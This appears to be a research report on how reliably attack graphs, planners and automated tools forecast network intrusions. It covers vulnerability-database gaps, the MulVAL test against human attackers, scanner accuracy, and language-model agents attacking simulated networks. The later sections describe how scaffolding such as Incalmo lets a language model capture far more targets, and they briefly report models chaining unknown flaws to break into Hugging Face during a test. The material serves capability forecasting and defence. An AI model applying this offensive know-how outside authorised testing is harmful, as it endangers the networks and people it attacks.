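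Missing details are a bigger problem for attack graphs. NIST used to try to enrich every CVE record, but a large backlog built up from early 2024. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and analysts could not catch up even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. NIST gave up the goal of enriching every record on April 15, 2026. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). All other flaws still get an entry, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, although users can ask it to enrich a particular record.

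NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. This saves work, but it removes a second score that could have exposed mistakes in the first.

Vulnerability records are most complete for widely used software and for flaws that attackers already exploit. A company that relies on obscure products may therefore get a sparse attack graph and look safer than it is. This is a particular problem for forecasting AI agents, because an agent with enough time might well try the products that human attackers have skipped.

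NIST was still looking for a long-term solution in late 2026. In August it published 30 questions about how to modernise its vulnerability database, including how to use AI, and took replies until October 13. In September the US cybersecurity agency CISA set out its own plan for better CVE data. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), experts doubted the plan, partly because it did not address the problem of software identifiers, which are standard names for products. Without them, a scanner and a database can fail to match the same program because they use different names for it.

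Lists of exploited flaws record things that happened, but their totals depend on how each list counts. Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. For the same months, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674. It counts any flaw that a catalogue first listed in that period, including flaws that are years old. Neither total is wrong, but someone who calibrated a forecast on Google's count and checked it against Zero Day Clock's would mistake the difference in counting for a nearly fivefold rise in exploitation.

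### What the databases leave out

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so public databases don't list it. Other vulnerabilities are known to the maker but not yet public. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that Anthropic claims to have found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. Until someone publishes such vulnerabilities, a graph that relies on public records omits the attack steps they allow.

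Vulnerability data also omits misconfigurations, because CVE numbers identify flaws in products rather than one organisation's careless settings. The saved password in the three-machine network would have no CVE number, yet two of the three attack paths depend on it. Some people who build attack graphs add misconfigurations themselves. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia point out in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* that the graphs usually also include ordinary services that work as intended, because attackers can combine them with other steps. But somebody has to inspect the network to identify which services and settings matter.

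Inspecting a company's network may not reveal whether a criminal has bought an employee's password, because that depends on events outside the network. An analyst can add a step to the graph that assumes a stolen password, but needs another source for its probability.

These omissions make an attack graph less reliable when it shows that the attacker has no path to the goal, which is its most useful result. The monotonicity assumption never produces this result wrongly, but missing data can, because the only path may depend on a flaw or password that nobody recorded.

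### AI and the supply of known flaws

The number of published flaws grew much faster in 2026 than specialists expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that in February FIRST, the international association of security teams that manages CVSS and EPSS, forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In May, Gamblin (2026) put the likely total at 65,632 in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count had passed 67,000 by September, when experts projected 96,000 for the whole year, and passed 100,000 in November. The November count was still within FIRST's wide interval but already exceeded the May and September estimates.

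AI is not the only cause. Gamblin, who helps produce FIRST's forecasts, attributes almost all of the excess between January and April to two organisations that greatly increased their reporting. Epoch AI notes a similar increase in 2024, when the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes.

The evidence that discovery has really increased is stronger for serious flaws in major products. Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, which excludes most of the hobby software. The monthly record was about 490 before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise,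 but that people may also have been looking harder.

Google found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are also more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run code on a machine from another machine (Kovacs 2026, *Google*). In an attack graph, these flaws connect machines to one another, so they can open more new paths than flaws that only help an attacker who is already on the machine.

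These errors and gaps make trends in path counts hard to interpret. If a researcher graphs the same network in January and again in August, the second graph may contain many more paths even though the software hasn't changed and no agent has improved. The extra paths come from flaws that existed in January but hadn't yet been published. Publication usually comes with a patch, which removes the new paths if the company installs it.

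Attackers may exploit a flaw within days of its publication. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent found on its own. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of publication and five more groups within seven days. The researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 to the rapid use of high-risk exploits like this one, "rather than a flood of new zero-days." This supports using public databases, since they do include these flaws, but an attack graph must be no more than a few days old to include them in time.

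### How errors grow along a path

Small errors in the data can become large ones in a forecast. If a hypothetical attack path has four independent steps, each with an estimated 0.8 chance of working, the estimated chance of completing it is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the true chance at each step is 0.5, it falls to 0.06, nearly seven times lower. Over ten steps, the chances are 0.11 and 0.001, a difference of about a hundredfold.

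Random errors partly cancel because some steps turn out easier than expected and others harder, but errors with a common source don't. For example, if a rule for converting severity scores into probabilities sets them too high, it's likely to do so at every step.

Missing records remove long attack paths from the graph more often than short ones. If the data include each flaw with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, a path that needs four flaws appears in the graph only 41 percent of the time. A graph built from a fairly complete database can therefore lack most of the longer exploit chains.

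The assumption that attack steps are independent often fails. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who exploits the same flaw on two machines in turn, with a 0.6 chance of success on each. The chance of succeeding on both is close to 0.6, rather than the 0.36 that multiplying gives, because an attacker who has succeeded once knows how to do it and will almost certainly succeed again. Wang and colleagues make the same point about experience and tools, and add that an ordinary attack graph can't represent this dependence because neither step is a precondition of the other.

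Dependence between alternative ways into a machine has the opposite effect and lowers the attacker's chance of success. Two independent ways in, each with a 0.6 chance of working, give the attacker a 0.84 chance that at least one works. If both require the same skill, an attacker without it fails at both, and the chance stays at 0.6. Assuming independence can therefore make long paths look too hard and networks with many similar flaws look too easy to enter. The effect could be large for an AI agent, because its copies all have the same abilities. If a single ability decided all four steps in the invented path, an agent with a 0.5 chance of having it would complete the path half the time, rather than the 6 percent calculated by assuming independence.

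### Turning severity scores into probabilities

Researchers have long known about these problems and have proposed several ways around them. Zhang and colleagues take their probabilities from CVSS, mainly from the access complexity rating, which describes how hard a flaw is to exploit. They give each step in their graphs a value such as 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, which they treat as the chance that the step works once all its preconditions hold.

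The first results were not very informative. One server had 67 vulnerabilities in four applications and got a 0.99 chance of compromise, while another had four vulnerabilities in two applications and still got 0.89. The department's system administrator thought the gap should be wider. The administrator considered ten flaws in one application less dangerous than one flaw in each of ten, because an attacker who doesn't know the one application can use none of its flaws.

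The researchers then grouped all the flaws in the same application and treated each group as a single obstacle, only as hard to overcome as the easiest flaw in it. The two figures became 0.98 and 0.73. Both were still high, partly because many of the flaws work only if a user opens something, and the model set the probability of that at 0.8 on servers where people rarely use such programs.

The method assumes that the attacker knows everything in the graph and tries every possible way in, so it is better suited to worst-case estimates than to forecasts about an agent. The grouping also relies on the judgement of an administrator who found the new figures more sensible, and nobody tested the 0.73 figure by attacking the servers.

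Wang and colleagues measure the effort an attack requires, which they call attack resistance, instead of its probability. They add the resistances of steps in sequence and combine alternatives like electrical resistors in parallel, so a second way in always lowers the total. In their example, which uses numbers they invented, three routes to the goal have resistances of 13, 16 and 23, and the whole network has a resistance of 11.9, slightly less than its easiest route. Their model can also lower the resistance of a step if the attacker has already done something similar. It assumes that someone can assign a sensible number to each exploit, and they acknowledge that the information for this is limited.

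### Exploitability that changes with age

A flaw usually becomes easier to exploit after publication, as people write and share attack code for it. Abraham and Nair account for this by multiplying the exploitability score by a weight. No attack code was available for the Java flaw with a score of 10.0, so its weight was 0.85 and its adjusted score 8.5. An older Java flaw had a base score of 8.6, but attack code for it was widely available, so its score stayed at 8.6 and it ranked as more exploitable.

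A lifecycle model by Stefan Frei and colleagues estimates how likely it is that an exploit or a patch exists a given number of days after a flaw becomes public. Analysts can use these estimates to recalculate an attack graph for each day and predict how the network's security will change if nobody intervenes.

They treat the attack as a Markov chain, a random walk in which the next move depends only on the present position. The chance that the attacker moves to a particular flaw is its score divided by the total score of all the flaws available at that point:

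p(i, j) = e(v_j) / Σ_k e(v_k)

Here e(v_j) is the exploitability score of flaw j. If two flaws are available with scores of 10 and 5, the attacker picks them with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. If both were half as exploitable, with scores of 5 and 2.5, the probabilities would be the same. The formula therefore describes which flaw the attacker chooses, but not whether the attempt works. In a chain of this type the attacker always reaches the goal eventually, so the model can be used to compare networks by how many moves that takes, but it can't be used to estimate an agent's chance of success.

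It also assumes that the attacker chooses the flaws with the best chance of success, and that exploits will keep appearing at their past pace. The second assumption looks doubtful now that several groups can exploit a flaw within a week of its publication. A curve fitted to older data would make new flaws look safe for too long.

The model also needs accurate publication dates. In November 2026, MITRE acknowledged that 87 percent of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication timestamps (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An error of a few hours would hardly matter, but an error of several days could cover the whole period in which attackers first act.

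### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker would need

No database can supply probabilities for flaws that nobody has found. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia, Singhal and Noel, 2010) instead counts the smallest number of different unknown flaws (zero-days), k, that an attacker would need to reach a goal. The paper treats a network with a larger k as safer because an attacker is less likely to have several zero-days at once than to have one.

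Suppose the administrator of the three-machine network repairs every known flaw but overlooks the saved password. An attacker could use one unknown flaw to take over the office computer, log in to the database server with the password, and use a second unknown flaw there to gain full control, so k is two. Deleting the password raises k to three, because the attacker then also needs an unknown flaw in the database program. The increase in k reflects the value of this repair, which has no CVE number or severity score.

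The k-zero-day safety method estimates k, the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a target. It assumes that any service or program might contain such a flaw, and that an attacker can use it after gaining the necessary access and connections. It counts flaws in the same software only once, which deals with the most obvious form of dependence. Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, but a program can efficiently check whether k is at least some small fixed number, such as three. The analyst still has to know about saved passwords and careless settings. If a saved password lets an attacker skip one of three flaws but is missing from the model, the program reports three when the answer is two.

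The count treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, although one in a hobby project may take an afternoon to find and one in a major operating system may take months. AI discovery also makes it less safe to assume that most attackers can't obtain several zero-days at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI, they chained at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. The value of k for a network may stay the same for years while the effort needed to find k zero-days falls, so a forecaster would have to measure that effort separately.

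## Tests of attack-graph predictions against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015) believed that *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* was the first published test of an attack graph's predictions against real attackers. Researchers had by then been building attack graphs for well over a decade. The tool they tested, MulVAL, predicted badly. Attacking teams took over machines more than three times as often when MulVAL had classed compromise as impossible as when it had classed it as possible.

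### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

The test took place in November 2012 on a cyber range, a simulated network for training or testing attackers and defenders. The range held more than a thousand virtual machines. The targets were 199 of these, divided among eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several sections separated by firewalls. The machines ran common versions of Windows and Linux with ordinary office and server software. Scripts simulated the staff, based on a week of recorded activity from 17 real computer users, except that the scripts opened every attachment and clicked every link they received.

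One attacking team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces. The teams had to find secret keys hidden in the eight networks. They worked from noon Tuesday to noon Thursday, used only public tools and publicly known exploits, and logged 134 break-in attempts. Screen recordings of some of the attackers closely matched these logs.

MulVAL took the layout of the networks from the range's configuration files and firewall rules, which were reliable, and the list of flaws from Nexpose, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Sommestad and Sandström also marked the machines whose users would open anything. They found 495,360 attack paths when searching to a depth of 60 steps. They then checked, for each machine, whether MulVAL had predicted that an attacker on the internet could gain full control and whether either team had done so.

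| MulVAL's prediction | Machines the teams took over | Machines they did not | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8 percent |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29 percent |

MulVAL's prediction matched the outcome for 91 of the 199 machines. Labeling every machine safe would have been correct for 159.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a machine that survives for two days may still be vulnerable. On some of the 74 machines in the top row, the teams never found an attack worth trying. On others they guessed passwords, sent infected emails or tried flaws in web applications, and they rarely used a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. The 74 are therefore only weak evidence against the graph, but the 34 are clear errors, because those attacks succeeded and so must have been possible.

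### A poor scan and a wrong rule

In all 34 cases, the teams used a flaw that Nexpose had not reported. They took over 40 machines, 24 of them through a single Windows flaw from 2008.

Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand and ran MulVAL again, which corrected only 7 of the 34 errors. On the other 27 machines, MulVAL now predicted access, but only to an ordinary account. This was because its rule for interpreting vulnerability data treated exploits over the network as giving the attacker an ordinary account, and only exploits run from inside the machine as giving full control. All seven flaws that the scanner had missed can give full control directly. When the researchers also overrode this rule, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks (their conclusion says all but one).

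After the first correction, MulVAL was right about 13 of the 40 machines, but partly by luck, since none of its paths to them fully matched what the teams had done. The paths included an extra step to gain full control from an ordinary account, or reused an account with full control from elsewhere in the network. A forecaster who counted steps or paths would therefore have got wrong numbers even for these machines.

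The 34 errors seem to have come from the scan, which is input to the graph, and from MulVAL's rule about accounts, which a programmer could change without changing how attack graphs work. The formalism, which links steps through their preconditions and effects, doesn't seem to have caused any of them, because in the reruns it led to the right machines once the facts and the rule were corrected. However, the researchers made these corrections after the attacks, when they knew which flaws mattered, and an administrator preparing a graph in advance would not know that.

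When the researchers counted an ordinary account as a success, the corrected graph included all 40 machines that the teams took over, but also the vast majority of those they failed to take over. A yes-or-no graph can't separate the two groups without success rates for the steps.

MulVAL also lacks rules for many kinds of attack. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) reviewed 938 publications that mention MulVAL and found 38 that extend it. Even with these extensions, the rules cover less than a quarter of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. A perfect scan would not help, because MulVAL can't use a fact that no rule refers to. The missing rules probably had little effect on the 2012 test, in which the successful attacks relied on known flaws, but they would matter more against an attacker with a wider range of techniques.

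### How far the result carries

Sommestad and Sandström tested only MulVAL. They argue that NetSPA and TVA share its basic design and weaknesses, so the result should apply to those tools too. The argument is convincing for the scanner errors, which would affect any tool that used the same scan, but less convincing for the rule about accounts, which another tool might not have.

The exercise was also artificial. Some machines had not been updated for a decade, and the networks had no custom-built software or large business systems. Only two teams took part, and they chose their own targets, so they may have spent hours on one machine and seconds on another. The researchers reply that old, well-documented flaws should have made prediction easier. They add that attackers looking for exploitable flaws should, if anything, have favoured the machines that MulVAL listed as possible.

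The 199 results are also not independent, which is a more serious problem. The machines were variations on 88 templates, and one flaw explains most of the successful attacks. If Nexpose had reported that flaw and MulVAL had interpreted it correctly, the strange finding that "impossible" machines were more likely to be compromised might well have disappeared. There is no reason to expect attack graphs to be wrong in this direction every time. The finding that "impossible" can't be trusted is more likely to hold in other tests, because any scanner that misses flaws useful to attackers could produce it.

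### How accurate scanners are

Scanners miss many vulnerabilities. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested seven popular scanners on a network of 28 machines in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*. The results were usable when the scanners could log in to the machines, but scanning alone did not find every vulnerability, and it was less accurate on Linux than on Windows. Sommestad and Sandström cite this study for the estimate that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. They also infer from it that Nessus, the scanner MulVAL's makers recommend, would have done no better than Nexpose.

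The thesis *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range* compared Nexpose with the open-source scanner OpenVAS. It measured how well their reports matched the software and flaws on the machines, and how similar repeated scans were. Neither scanner was both accurate and consistent, so attack-graph path counts could also vary from one scan to the next.

A flaw that a scanner reports may still be hard to exploit. For *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020), two researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency scanned 1,179 machines on a cyber range, then had a program attack the reported flaws using Metasploit, a public collection of exploits. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which 45 exploits, tried across 1,223 configurations, succeeded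 eight times.

The average combines exploits with very different success rates. Among those that the program tried at least ten times, the most reliable worked in 40 of 53 attempts. The Windows flaw it targets, which the Nexpose scanner missed in 2012, was therefore unusually easy to exploit.

The 3.2 percent figure also makes exploitation look harder than it would be for a skilled attacker. The program left most settings at their default values. When an exploit could not automatically detect the target's exact version, the program tried every listed version in turn, so many failures were wrong guesses. A person or capable AI agent that studied the target first would probably waste fewer attempts.

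Holm and Rodhe used the results to train a model that predicts from scan data whether an exploit will work. Its accuracy was 98.2 percent, but failure was so common that a model predicting failure every time would have scored above 96 percent. Its F1 score of 0.73 out of 1 is more informative because it reflects both how many of the predicted successes were real and how many of the real successes the model found. Such a model could supply some of the success rates that attack graphs lack, but only for an attacker as mechanical as the program.

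### Severity scores compared with real attacks

Some analysts skip the graph and combine the CVSS scores of all the flaws on a machine into one number. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested 18 ways of doing this, using data from an international defence exercise with more than 100 participants, in which attackers broke into systems 34 times. None of the metrics correlated strongly with the time an attacker needed to break in.

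Metrics that used more of the CVSS data did somewhat better, and those based only on a machine's worst vulnerability looked less promising. This is some evidence against treating a system as only as secure as its weakest point. But all 34 attacks succeeded, so the study can't show whether the scores would predict which attacks will fail.

### Models judged by experts

Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, tried to do without a full list of flaws. They developed the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL) and then a successor, P2CySeMoL (Holm, Shahzad and colleagues, 2015). The newer model contains estimates of how attacks and defences affect each other, so the user only has to describe the machines and how they connect. Its developers checked it against published research, expert opinion, experiments and case studies.

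The thesis *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* tested P2CySeMoL with a kind of Turing test, as researchers had done earlier with CySeMoL. Four security experts and the model each produced attack paths for the same industrial control system. The paths were all written in a standard form, and a fifth expert graded them by how probable they seemed. The model's paths scored as well as the human experts' paths, consistent with the earlier result for CySeMoL.

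Nobody attacked the system, so the test shows only that one expert found the paths believable, not whether they would work. If experts tend to overlook the same routes, a model that also misses them could still get a perfect score. The test also used a generic model of a control system, and the fifth expert worked for the company that collaborated on the thesis.

Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter comparison with coreLang, a later KTH language that generates attack graphs and simulates attacks on them. On average the simulations gave better assessments than human experts, although some experts did better on some questions. Both clearly beat random guessing. According to the project description, *coreLang validation*, the comparison also drew on data from penetration-testing training, in which people practise authorised break-ins. The researchers were testing their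 own language and had predicted this outcome. Still, the result suggests that a graph can reasonably substitute for an expert's judgement when the system is described well. The study didn't measure how many real attacks both the expert and the graph would miss.

### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2012 test directly, with another tool or with newer software. Baiardi and Sammartino (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework for the Validation of Twin-Based Cyber Defense*, note a lack of realistic data on intrusions that use new attack strategies. Tests of automated attackers, such as Holm and Helgeson's (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, measure how much of a network a program can capture but don't check a graph's predictions.

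*Hierarchical Modeling of Cyber Assets in Kill Chain Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Husák and Čeleda, 2024) uses data from an exercise in which six teams defended identical copies of a network against attackers. The researchers built an attack graph for each team from network traffic records, system logs and a vulnerability database, and wrote rules for almost 60 ATT&CK techniques and subtechniques. From the attacks in the exercise, they identified 13 goals that a complete graph should contain. The graphs for five teams each contained four or five of these goals, and the graph for the sixth contained one.

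Sadlek and colleagues explain that they didn't cover every technique, used a limited number of vulnerabilities, and probably received too little data from the sixth team's network. These are again problems with the input and the rules. The study's results can't be compared with those of the 2012 test, because the study counts goals instead of machines and doesn't report how many predicted attacks failed. But it shows that an automatically built graph can still miss most of what attackers do.

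The path counts varied far more than the networks did. The six graphs had between about 1,700 and 164,400 paths of at most 18 nodes. The graph with the fewest paths contained four of the 13 goals, while another with 144,700 paths contained only one goal. The researchers attribute the high counts to overlapping and reordered paths.

### No upper limit for AI agents

An attack graph can set an upper limit on what an agent could reach only if it contains every path. In the 2012 test, MulVAL's graphs left out the routes to 34 of the 40 machines that human attackers took over, even though the attackers had only two days, public tools and known exploits. An agent with more time, or with the ability to find zero-days, could use even more routes that the graphs leave out.

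MulVAL listed 80 machines as possible to take over, but only six of the 40 machines the teams took were on that list. Comparing only the totals would hide this mismatch and make 80 look like a safe upper limit. The teams took fewer than 80 because they left most of the listed machines alone. An agent that also took those machines, along with the 34 unlisted ones, would have exceeded 80.

The graph doesn't set a lower limit on what an agent can do either, since a listed path may fail when someone tries it. To learn what an agent can do, researchers have to let it attack and then record the routes it takes, including those that nobody planned. Human testers' performance isn't an upper limit either, since purpose-built agents can outperform most of them on a live company network, as Jones (2025) reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

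## Planning programs as simulated attackers

An attack graph shows the steps open to any attacker. A planner chooses a sequence of steps, so it is closer to a model of one attacker. Some planning programs also carry out the steps, so researchers can run them many times on the same network and count the machines they capture. Researchers also know exactly which actions these programs had available, which nobody knows about a human team or a language model.

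### From insider attacks to a commercial product

Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, credits Boddy and colleagues with bringing the problem to AI planning in 2005. Their model described insider attacks, including physical acts such as looking over someone's shoulder. It became a test problem in the 2008 International Planning Competition.

Core Security, which sells software for penetration testing (authorised break-ins), took a more technical approach. In its model, which Lucangeli, Sarraute and Richarte published in 2010, the attacker comes from outside and every action is a known exploit. To use an exploit, the attacker must already control a machine that can connect to the target, and the target must run the right version of the right software. The attacker then gains control of the target, which takes time. The planner looks for the quickest way to the goal.

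Hoffmann, whose planner Core Security adapted, points out that this problem is simpler than it looks. The network never changes, the attacker never loses anything it has gained (monotonicity), and every action is a hop from one machine to another. If there is only one goal machine, planning amounts to finding the shortest path to it through the network, which doesn't require a planner. Core Security used one anyway because it was cheaper than writing new software, could handle more complicated actions later, and could suggest several attacks for a person to review.

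The planner needs the configuration of every machine before it starts. Core Security's product therefore scanned the whole network first and gave the planner the most plausible configuration. This took time and created a lot of network traffic, and the scans still left some uncertainty. A real intruder would usually scan a little, try something, and use the result to decide what to do next.

### Planning with incomplete knowledge

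Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann modelled this behaviour in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013) as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process is a series of choices with penalties and rewards, in which the result of each choice depends only on the current situation and possibly on chance. "Partially observable" means that the person choosing can't see the whole situation. A doctor treating an unknown illness faces this kind of problem. Tests cost money but narrow down the possible illnesses, and a failed treatment also gives the doctor information about the illness.

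The simulated attacker's *belief* is a list of the configurations the target might have, with a probability for each. A scan or a failed exploit rules out some configurations and makes others more likely. The attacker then either gives up or chooses the action with the highest expected value, taking into account what it might learn and do afterwards.

In the researchers' example, the attacker controls one machine and wants to capture its neighbour. It has two exploits, each for a different program, but a single protective setting blocks both. The setting was off at the last inspection, 30 days ago, and has probably been switched on since. Capturing the neighbour earns 100 points, and every action deducts 10.

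Suppose a scan shows that the first program is present. The exploit for the second program then has about a 20 percent chance of working. Its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points, so it is worth trying. But if the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protective setting is probably on. The second exploit's chance of working then drops to about 5 percent and its expected value to 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 points, so the attacker gives up.

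A POMDP can therefore represent steps that fail for the same reason, whereas most attack graph calculations treat such steps as independent. It also avoids unnecessary scans, since the attacker looks for a program only when planning to exploit it.

The disadvantage is state explosion. The example has 19 possible states for one machine, not counting the state for giving up, so ten such machines would have 19¹⁰ combinations, or about six trillion. Sarraute and colleagues avoided this by solving a separate POMDP for each machine and combining the answers according to how the network was connected. On networks of up to six machines, where they could compare this approximation with the full solution, it lost about 2 percent of the attack's value on average and 14 percent at worst. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, the approximation took less than 37 seconds to compute.

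These were simulations, and the researchers did not settle whether their method was more efficient than scanning everything and running an ordinary planner. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still called the answer uncertain seven years after the method first appeared.

### Realism against computing cost

Hoffmann compares three ways of handling the attacker's uncertainty.

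| Model | What the attacker knows | What decides whether an exploit works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | The full configuration of every machine | Its preconditions | Ignores uncertainty |
| Markov decision process | A fixed success rate for each exploit | Chance | Learns nothing about the target from failure |
| POMDP | The probability of each possible configuration, updated after every action | The target's hidden configuration | Too slow for whole networks, and the starting probabilities are hard to obtain |

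The middle option can use statistics that penetration testers already collect on how often each exploit works, but it can greatly overstate the chance of success when the attacker retries an exploit. If an exploit has a 30 percent success rate and the attacker may try it ten times, the model gives a 97 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But the exploit may work on 30 percent of machines and never on the other 70 percent, however often the attacker repeats it. Hoffmann suggests allowing each exploit only once per target.

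That rule suits a program with ready-made exploits. It is too strict for a language-model agent, which can read the error message and write a different version of the exploit. A forecaster would have to find out how similar an agent's second attempt is to its first, because that determines how much retrying helps.

Hoffmann also proposes describing attackers by their budgets. The planner would look for the attack most likely to reach the goal within a fixed budget. This is useful for forecasting because an AI agent's budget could be money or computing time, and the same agent could get very different results with $10 and $10,000.

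Much of the later research was nevertheless on the easier problem. Cody lists 12 studies of programs that learn to attack through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and 11 of them give the program full knowledge of the simulated network's state. Their networks have as many as 1,024 machines, but a program with full knowledge doesn't have to search for them. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) returns to the harder problem, in which the attacker discovers the network bit by bit.

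### Four tools on the same network

Simulations can't show whether a planned attack would work on real software, so Holm and Helgeson, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, had four automated tools attack the same cyber range. They searched GitHub for tools that could find and attack machines without human help, and narrowed 23,257 projects to five candidates. Two didn't work well enough to test, which left Caldera, Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit. The researchers added Lore, which their own agency had built.

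All four tools use rules to work out which actions are possible. Lore and Deep Exploit then rank those actions with machine-learning models, while Caldera and Infection Monkey use only rules. None of them uses a language model. Tools such as PentestGPT did not qualify because they needed a person to guide them.

The network had 56 machines in eight segments. An attacker could reach two of the segments only through another segment. Each test began with access to one Windows or Linux machine, as either an administrator or an ordinary user. The tool ran for six hours without interruption, and the researchers then restored every machine to its original state. They completed 283 tests in November and December 2024, a total of about 1,700 hours.

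The table shows the averages over all tests. The machine where the tool started doesn't count as taken over, so the maximum in that column is 55.

| Tool | Machines found (of 56) | Machines taken over (of 55) | ATT&CK techniques supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 (97 percent) | 49 percent |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 (7 percent) | 54 percent |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 10 percent |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 6 percent |

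All four tools attacked the same network, so the differences in their results came from the tools. The network's attack graph would have been the same for all four, and no one could have predicted from its path count that one tool would take nearly everything and two would take nothing.

The number of techniques was no better a guide. Caldera supports slightly more of the ATT&CK catalogue than Lore, yet it took over machines only when it started as a Windows administrator. This is partly because the test used a profile with 162 actions, while the coverage figure is based on more than 2,000. But Caldera also lacked some actions needed to build on one success to reach the next. It could not raise its own privileges when it started as an ordinary Windows user, or log in to other machines in several ways with the passwords it collected.

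Lore exploited flaws in some of the Linux machines, collected and cracked passwords there, used them to enter more machines, and passed through one protected segment to reach the other. It captured nearly every machine within about three hours, whichever access it started with.

Taking more actions didn't help the weaker tools. Deep Exploit tried about 2,000 exploits and 4,000 web probes but never chose an exploit that worked. Infection Monkey performed about 130,000 actions in the Linux tests, mostly checking possible addresses for machines. A log with thousands of attack steps may therefore contain no exploit chain.

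The 97 percent figure probably overstates how well Lore would do elsewhere. Holm and Helgeson acknowledge that Lore had an advantage because the network resembled ones it had encountered before, although they had not trained its models on this network. They also say that testing Caldera as supplied put it at a disadvantage, because users normally have to add their own actions and planning rules.

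No machine had antivirus software or any other active defence. A monitoring system recorded alerts, but nobody acted on them. On average, each tool triggered roughly 8,600 to 10,000 high-severity alerts per test, and Lore triggered the most. A defender who responded to even a few of them might have stopped the attack early.

Holm and Helgeson think the rules mattered much more than the machine learning. The learned models helped Lore choose a sensible action, but it could choose only from actions that somebody had already programmed.

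### Do graphs and plans help language-model agents?

Unlike planning programs, language models can attempt almost anything but often lose track of what they are doing, so an explicit graph or plan might help them. Several groups have tested this, usually while changing something else at the same time.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report the largest improvement, in *Incalmo*. They built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 try to attack each one five times. When the model wrote its own commands, with instructions an expert had helped write, it captured at least one important machine or set of data in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, the same model did so in 37.

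Incalmo divides the work between a language model and ordinary programs. The model selects one of five broad tasks, and the programs carry it out: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining privileges, searching for information or taking data out. Incalmo also records everything discovered so far and builds an attack graph from that record. The graph grows during the attack, unlike the graphs that administrators build from a complete description of a network. The model can query the graph for possible paths to a target.

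To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed some and repeated the test on ten networks with ten language models. Without the five broad tasks, none of the models succeeded on any network, even though they could still consult the graph and use 19 smaller ready-made actions. When the models kept the broad tasks but could not consult the graph or the record, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

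The graph may therefore have helped, but this experiment can't show how much, because the researchers removed it together with the record of discoveries, and the programs that carried out the tasks still used both. Reliable actions clearly made the larger difference. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for the frontier models that governments now test on cyber ranges.

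In many attempts, the model also stopped after one success when it could have used the graph to find further paths. Incalmo captured every important target in only 9 of the 40 networks, so the figure of 37 is weak evidence of how many exploit chains it could complete. The networks had no defenders, and Incalmo used only known vulnerabilities.

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of plans more directly. Five language models had to move through a small Windows network to reach a protected file. In one version, an expert supplied a list of nine steps. In another, the model wrote its own list. In the fully autonomous version, the model received only the goal and its starting access, and built its own graph of the network from what it found.

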